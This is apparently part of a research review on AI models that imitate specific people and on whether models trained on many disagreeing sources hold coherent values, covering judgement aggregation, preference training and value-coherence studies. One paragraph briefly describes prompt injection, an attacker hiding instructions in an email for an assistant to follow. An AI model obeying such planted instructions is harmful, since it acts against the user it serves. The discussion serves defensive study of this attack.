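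Annoni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a system could be a person's "twin". In the weakest sense, the system only has to produce what the person might plausibly have said. A stronger sense also requires access to the information that shaped the person, and consistent values across work, family and friendships. The strongest requires experiences like the person's own. They conclude that current systems are not twins in any of these senses.

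For the weakest sense, Annoni and colleagues rely on a test of a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Researchers put ten questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably tell his answers from the model's. But random guessing among five answers would be right only 20% of the time, so people can reliably beat chance and still often be fooled. The pass rates in *IMPersona* also suggest that similarity of output is a matter of degree. The weak correlations between survey twins and their originals support their view more clearly.

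Their second sense raises a problem that even a model of one person can have. Mira speaks differently to her manager and to her sister. If a single model learns both relationships, it may tell the manager something Mira told only her sister, which Annoni and colleagues call "context leakage". This could arise in the same way as identity interference, from shared weights and a weak label for the audience, but it happens within one identity, so separate training for each person wouldn't prevent it.

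They also object that people change while a trained model stays the same. This applies to models of living people. A griefbot has nearly the opposite problem, because the mourner's corrections may keep changing the bot's views after the dead person's own views can no longer change.

Other philosophers reject "twin" as too weak. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp argue that a twin is a closely related but distinct individual, whereas these systems aim to simulate one specific person, and they proposed "AI SIM" (AI simulated mind) instead. Annoni and colleagues reply that "twin" is already too strong, and that "simulated mind" suggests more psychological accuracy than language models can deliver.

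*From AI SIM to AI twinning* (2026) argues for keeping both terms by placing systems on a spectrum of imitation, simulation, emulation and replication. A system can move along the spectrum as it improves, but it may also belong at several points at once. For example, a griefbot might reproduce someone's greetings almost perfectly but their political views unreliably. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues define such a model more modestly, as one that can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and style.

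Whether the personal part of a model predicts better than a population average matters more than what the model is called, and in medicine this could affect someone's treatment. Earlier researchers had proposed using population data to predict what an unconscious patient would want. Critics objected that these predictions wouldn't rest on the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu propose a personalised predictor in response. But if its personal part is too weak, it would give the population's answer in the patient's own words, and relatives might trust that answer more because it sounded like the patient.

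### Branwen's case for separate training

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes giving each user a model whose weights learn that user's personality, values and preferences, which goes much further than a prompt and a memory file. The model would imitate the user and replace the default assistant, and the user could delegate work to it.

The model would first train on the user's emails, chats and notes. It would then keep training as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. It would also ask the user questions when it was uncertain. Mixing in a little old data would guard against forgetting. Branwen estimates that this would cost more than three times as much as running an ordinary model, and suggests planning for over $1,000 a month. Continual training would partly answer the objection that a twin stays the same while the person changes.

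He argues that prompting is a poor way to imitate people. He thinks GPT-3 imitated him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the later model is far more capable and had more of his writing available. This is one writer's impression, but it fits Kang and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models and those of *IMPersona*, where fine-tuning outperformed prompting.

His other main argument is that imitating a specific person could make an assistant more secure. A general assistant serves anyone, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email and hope that the assistant follows them. Branwen speculates that a model that has learned to imitate Mira would treat such an email as she would, as a message from a stranger. However, a model that imitates her well might also fall for the same scams she does.

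Security is a stronger argument for separate training than imitation quality is. Branwen suggests that personality and moral values vary along few dimensions and may take only kilobits to describe. If so, a shared model with a small private component for each user might imitate them about as well as separate models would. Sui and colleagues' system achieved this on simple tasks with eight numbers per user. But a shared model would still serve many people, which Branwen wants to avoid.

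In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, and he has founded a startup to develop the idea. His proposal gives no results. The planned data include group-chat logs from IRC with more than a million messages by him. If the model is trained to predict every line in those logs, it will also learn to imitate the people he was talking to, even though it is meant to imitate only him. He plans to test the prototype on recent comments of his that were left out of training. Running the same test on two versions, one trained on every line and one on his lines alone, would show whether learning the other speakers makes the imitation of him worse.

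Branwen imagines a single model that learns to imitate every member of the US Congress and simulates a debate among them within minutes. He also mentions giving each member a separate model. Comparing the two approaches would be a good test of identity interference, because members vote on the same bills, often in opposite ways, and their voting records could be used to check which version predicts each member better.

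## Whether many human sources give coherent values

A single model trained to imitate every member of Congress would have to learn hundreds of opposed positions on the same bills. Even if it imitated each member perfectly, we would still not know what it favours when nobody tells it whom to imitate, or whether those judgements are coherent. Value coherence is the degree to which a model's value judgements are compatible with one another and stay the same across questions and contexts.

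A model trained on the writing of people who disagree doesn't necessarily absorb their disagreement, and even if it does, its own values could still be coherent.

### From disagreement to incoherence

A model trained on ratings from people who disagree can lose the information that they disagreed. Suppose half of a group rate a reply 10 out of 10 and the other half rate it 0, while everyone rates a second reply 5. A model that learns only average ratings gives both replies 5, so its scores don't distinguish a divisive reply from a mediocre one.

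A model can also represent a disagreement without having incoherent values of its own, just as a historian can explain both sides of a war. The labelled model supports the office move 90% of the time as Ana and 20% of the time as Ben, but it might always oppose the move as the default assistant.

Some evidence from models' activations supports this separation. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies without any instruction about values to their replies when a system prompt told them to prioritise one, such as tradition. For each of ten values, the paper computed one direction in the model's activations for the unprompted replies and another for the prompted ones. The two directions partly overlapped, and steering along either made the model express the value. But the part specific to the prompted direction also made the model follow instructions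 more closely, even in translation. So when a model defends tradition because a prompt tells it to, part of the change is a greater tendency to follow instructions. Because the directions overlap, a role could still affect the default assistant, as the stories about bees and crows did.

Incoherent values in a model don't show that its sources disagreed with each other. A model trained on one person who praises free trade in some letters and tariffs in others could contradict itself just as badly.

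### Three consistent people and an inconsistent majority

A group's combined judgements can be inconsistent even when each member's judgements are consistent. Researchers in judgement aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgements, have worked out when this happens. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) gives an example about government spending, here with names added. Let p be "we can afford a budget deficit" and q be "we should spend more on education".

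| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person in the table has consistent views. Cem, for instance, would spend more on education if the country could afford a deficit, but thinks it can't. Yet most of the people accept p, most accept that p implies q, and most reject q.

The problem became known through a legal example. In 1986, Kornhauser and Sager described three judges who must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. Majorities can answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Kornhauser later named this the "doctrinal paradox", and Pettit and others showed in the early 2000s that it affects any group that must settle connected questions. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes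 in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

This literature is about courts and committees, so applying it to language models is a prediction. Suppose a developer trains an unlabelled model on equal amounts of text by Ann, Ben and Cem, and the model learns the correct mixture. In a fresh conversation, it then accepts p with probability 2/3, "if p, then q" with probability 2/3, and q with probability 1/3. If the developer asks each question in a separate conversation at a temperature of 0.1, each answer matches the majority 99.9% of the time, so the model nearly always contradicts itself by accepting p and "if p, then q" but rejecting q. At a temperature of 1, it does this 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

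The result changes if the model's input includes its earlier answers. Suppose the developer pastes the first two answers, both yes, into the conversation before asking about q. Only Ann accepts both statements, so the model answers as Ann would and accepts q. Its answers are now consistent, although most of the people it learned from reject q.

List describes a rule for committees that works the same way, the "sequential priority procedure". The group votes on the questions in a fixed order, but when its earlier decisions settle a question, it follows them instead of the vote. The outcome can depend on the order. If the group first accepts p and then rejects q, it must reject "if p, then q", as Ben does. If it first accepts "if p, then q" and then rejects q, it must reject p, as Cem does. A model that sees its earlier answers should likewise end up with Ann's, Ben's or Cem's position, depending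 on which two answers the developer shows it. A user could therefore get three consistent but incompatible political outlooks from one model by changing only the order of the questions.

The model's probabilities are coherent. If p has probability 2/3 and "if p, then q" has probability 2/3, the laws of probability require q to have a probability of at least 1/3 (2/3 + 2/3 − 1), and it does. An average of consistent people's probabilities always obeys these laws. The contradiction appears only when the model turns each probability into a yes or no separately. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) covers only such yes-or-no judgements, not degrees of confidence.

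### Ways out of the contradiction

List and Pettit proved that no clever alternative to majority voting removes the problem entirely. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two independent statements and a third that connects them, such as "if p, then q". It imposes four conditions on a rule for combining judgements:

- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
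- The group's judgements are always consistent, and they settle every question.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the rule is the same for all questions.
- Everyone has equal weight.

No rule can have all four properties. If everyone wrote the same amount, an unlabelled model that answers each question in a fresh conversation at low temperature has the last two. No setting of such a model's weights can therefore guarantee consistent answers for every group of people it might learn from.

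Each solution gives up one of the conditions, and most have a counterpart in language models. Letting a model see its earlier answers gives up the third condition. Another solution is to leave some questions unanswered. List notes that a group can't contradict itself on three connected statements if it accepts only those that more than two-thirds of its members accept. If fewer than a third of the members reject each statement, at least one member accepts all three, and since that member is consistent, the three statements are too. But in the example each majority is exactly two-thirds, so a model that followed this rule would answer none of the questions. With ten statements that can't all be true together, the threshold rises to 90%.

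The problem also disappears if people can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. A model trained on people who differ only in how left-wing they are should therefore contradict itself less than one trained on people whose views on religion, trade and the environment don't fit a single ordering.

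Pauly and van Hees showed that if we give up equal weight but keep the other conditions, one person's views must decide everything. Training the default assistant to have a single character resembles this solution, and the assistant's judgements are then only as consistent as that character's.

Despite the large theoretical literature on the paradox, it is unclear how often it arises among real groups, as *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) states. A developer could test the prediction by training one model on Ann, Ben and Cem and another on three people who agree, then asking both models the same connected questions in separate conversations. If the first model gave contradictory answers more often, disagreement among its sources would be the likely cause.

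### Preference training as a Borda count

Chat models also learn from people's judgements of their replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices, and further training teaches the chat model to write high-scoring replies. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

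P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. The formula has no place for who made the comparison.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what such a model learns when the people disagree. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't visible to the model, such as a rater's identity. Its theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any scores. Under these conditions, the scores rank replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers a reply to one of the alternatives.

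Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B wins, although most people prefer A to B. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average matches its real one, even if this makes individual comparisons wrong. Here, the best-fitting scores predict that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. So the model's preference between two replies depends on which other replies the raters saw.

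These scores can't form a cycle, however much the raters disagree. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But preference training can produce a consistent ranking that none of the raters holds, as it does here, where the model learns B, A, C.

The orderliness also applies only to comparisons between the reward model's scores. The highest-scoring reply to a question about budget deficits may still be inconsistent with the highest-scoring reply to one about education. The chat model may also learn the scores imperfectly.

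Borda counts ignore how strongly people feel. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant advises students on paying for college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant adds 10 points of value for each of the 20% of users who need it and subtracts 1 point for everyone else. It then adds 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much.

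Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the earlier example pretended to rank the replies A, C, B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range is a sign that something hidden, such as disagreement among raters, affects people's judgements. They tested this on data in which some raters judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the reply accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

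The wider range helped identify replies that were helpful but dangerous. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A version that scored each reply by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The hidden difference here was between two sets of instructions, but a developer could use the same method to find where raters' values conflict.

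### How orderly models' preferences are

The strongest evidence for unified values in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten times in each order. Then they fitted a utility model, which gives each event x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts

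P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

If a model's choices came from one underlying ranking, these values should predict comparisons left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues report that they predicted 92.0% of these correctly for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with a quarter if the choices were made by coin toss. The fit also improved with general ability across models (correlation 0.76).

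This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models express a different source's values each time. But it doesn't show whose values the ranking reflects, and the reward model that ranked the replies B, A, C would also pass the test for cycles. Combining the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picked whichever event was presented first would reverse its preference when the order changed, but the analysis would record it as indifferent.

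Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence. They turned 100 of the descriptions into "ladders" of seven versions, from worst to best. A recession, for example, would range from most severe to mildest. They compared each version with the same 30 other statements, again 20 times per pair. If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other event half the time, it should prefer a mild one to that event at least as often. Each model produced 3,000 sets of seven preference rates, and a set passed only if the rate never fell from one version to the next better one.

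On average, 59.5% of the sets passed. Models ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time on average when comparing them directly, so the failures weren't due to a misunderstanding of the ladders. A model could prefer the mild recession to the moderate one and still choose the moderate one more often when each was compared with the same alternative.

The pass rate needs careful reading, though, because a line fails if it dips slightly even once but passes if it is completely flat. The table compares the pass rate with the share of sets that showed a statistically significant trend across the ladder.

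| Model | No reversals | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, without reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5, with reasoning | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5, pretrained version | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its rates hardly changed from the bottom of a ladder to the top, so part of its apparent coherence may come from not responding to differences between the versions. The pretrained GLM model had the lowest pass rate but followed the ladders closely overall. Ajayi and colleagues measured its preferences from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip would have counted as a failure. "40% incoherent" would therefore be a misleading summary of the results, but they do show that a good overall fit can hide many local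 reversals.

Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered it for GLM-4.5. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 did better than the largest both with and without reasoning, so size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results would suggest.

Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that reversals are linked to disagreement among the sources. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species, where they think the training text contains less disagreement. But religion had only one ladder and personal freedom only three, so the wording of a few statements could have produced the difference. The study also didn't measure disagreement in the training text on these subjects. To test the link, researchers would need a measure of disagreement for each statement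 and enough ladders to see whether reversals become more common as disagreement increases.

### Repeated questions and longer answers

A model can have orderly preferences on average and still change its answer from one run to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji went with a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. The models gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the tweets, while their answers to maths questions hardly varied. Answers to subjective questions can therefore be unstable even at a low temperature, though choosing an emoji reveals little about values.

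As with Costa and Vicente's personas, a near tie between answers is enough to cause this instability. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 55%, five runs at this temperature will include both answers 79% of the time. So when a model's answers change between runs, it often has no strong preference. This could be because its sources disagree or because it lacks relevant information.

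In the main part of the same study, Zhang and colleagues compared models' values with people's. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and concern for others' welfare. They scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same scales. The models clustered in a small area at the edge of the range of human values, and most were further from even the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. Of the 21 models that the researchers report in detail, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of people in any national group.

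This study is the clearest case of diverse sources producing less diverse output. If the models had answered as a randomly chosen person each time, their answers would have varied about as much as a population's, but they varied much less. However, the study measured the models' default answers. The same models might still reproduce many other outlooks when prompted, so the result doesn't show that they failed to learn how people disagree.

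The length of an answer also affects which values a model seems to hold. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five families of small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose their health status. In the short format, the model chose actions, and the researchers inferred its values from those choices. A model that often chose disclosure would score higher on honesty and lower on privacy. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

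The two formats gave only weakly correlated values. Lists of five arguments also matched longer lists poorly. Training the models as assistants improved the match between short and long answers only modestly, and consistency was lower for social and political questions than for everyday dilemmas. The mismatch between formats may come partly from the measurements, since a choice between two actions and the order of ten arguments are different kinds of evidence. The comparison between long lists avoids that problem because the researchers scored them the same way.

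These results are compatible with the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues reported. A model can rank 500 events consistently when every question has the same format and still emphasise different values when it writes an essay. Predicting how an assistant will advise people therefore requires testing it in the format those people will use.

### A patchwork or a single character

Pretraining exposes a model to far more people than any group of raters includes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the worry that the assistant could be a patchwork of these people's personas, which "may value things we never intended". Its remedy is to include one well-defined character in the pretraining text.

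The researchers started from a written constitution, a set of principles for the character. Another model read part of a document and wrote a first-person comment on how the passage related to those principles. The researchers inserted these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, each after a marker for the assistant. The model being trained therefore learned both what people write and how this one character responds to it. Later training on conversations used the same character, so that the model would connect it with its role as the assistant. The researchers call this step "persona binding".

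The main experiment trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. One version had the comments in its data throughout pretraining, another had them only near the end, and a third never had them. All three then had the same training on conversations. In moral dilemmas unlike those in the training data, the first version chose the misaligned option about 18 percentage points less often than the version without comments, and about 19 points less often than the version with late comments. With smaller models and less data, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points.

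The order of the models' values changed too. The models that saw the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. A model that puts truthfulness first would report them, even though patients might lose access to the drug.

Two further tests suggest that the character did more than supply information about the principles. In small models, third-person comments barely improved constitution-following over ordinary pretraining. In the other test, the researchers left out of the later training every example that cited a particular principle. The model with comments still cited that principle 21% as often as it did after the full training, while the ordinary model never cited it.

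But these tests only measure whether the assistant follows one constitution. They don't measure coherence, which would require checking whether its answers to connected questions, like the three about deficits and education, are compatible. They also can't show that the ordinary model scored lower because it learned from many different sources. It may have had less training on these principles.

A defender of ordinary training can reply that the patchwork doesn't matter much, because later training imposes one character anyway. The persona selection model predicts roughly this, and the narrow cluster of values across 106 models and the orderly preferences in large models both fit this prediction.

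*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* accepts that later training determines which character the assistant becomes, but concludes that it can't instil values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples in the later training from 0% to 60% made the models more resistant to harmful requests but barely changed their scores on the constitution and the dilemmas. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers' later training consisted of 300,000 single exchanges for the model to imitate, without any reinforcement learning. They note that leading developers now spend about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Training on that scale might instil values that theirs couldn't.

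The character also weakened when the researchers trained the finished models further on chemistry lessons. Every model did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, although those with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples recovered most of the loss. An assistant that starts with a single character can therefore lose part of it through training that has nothing to do with values and introduces no rival character.
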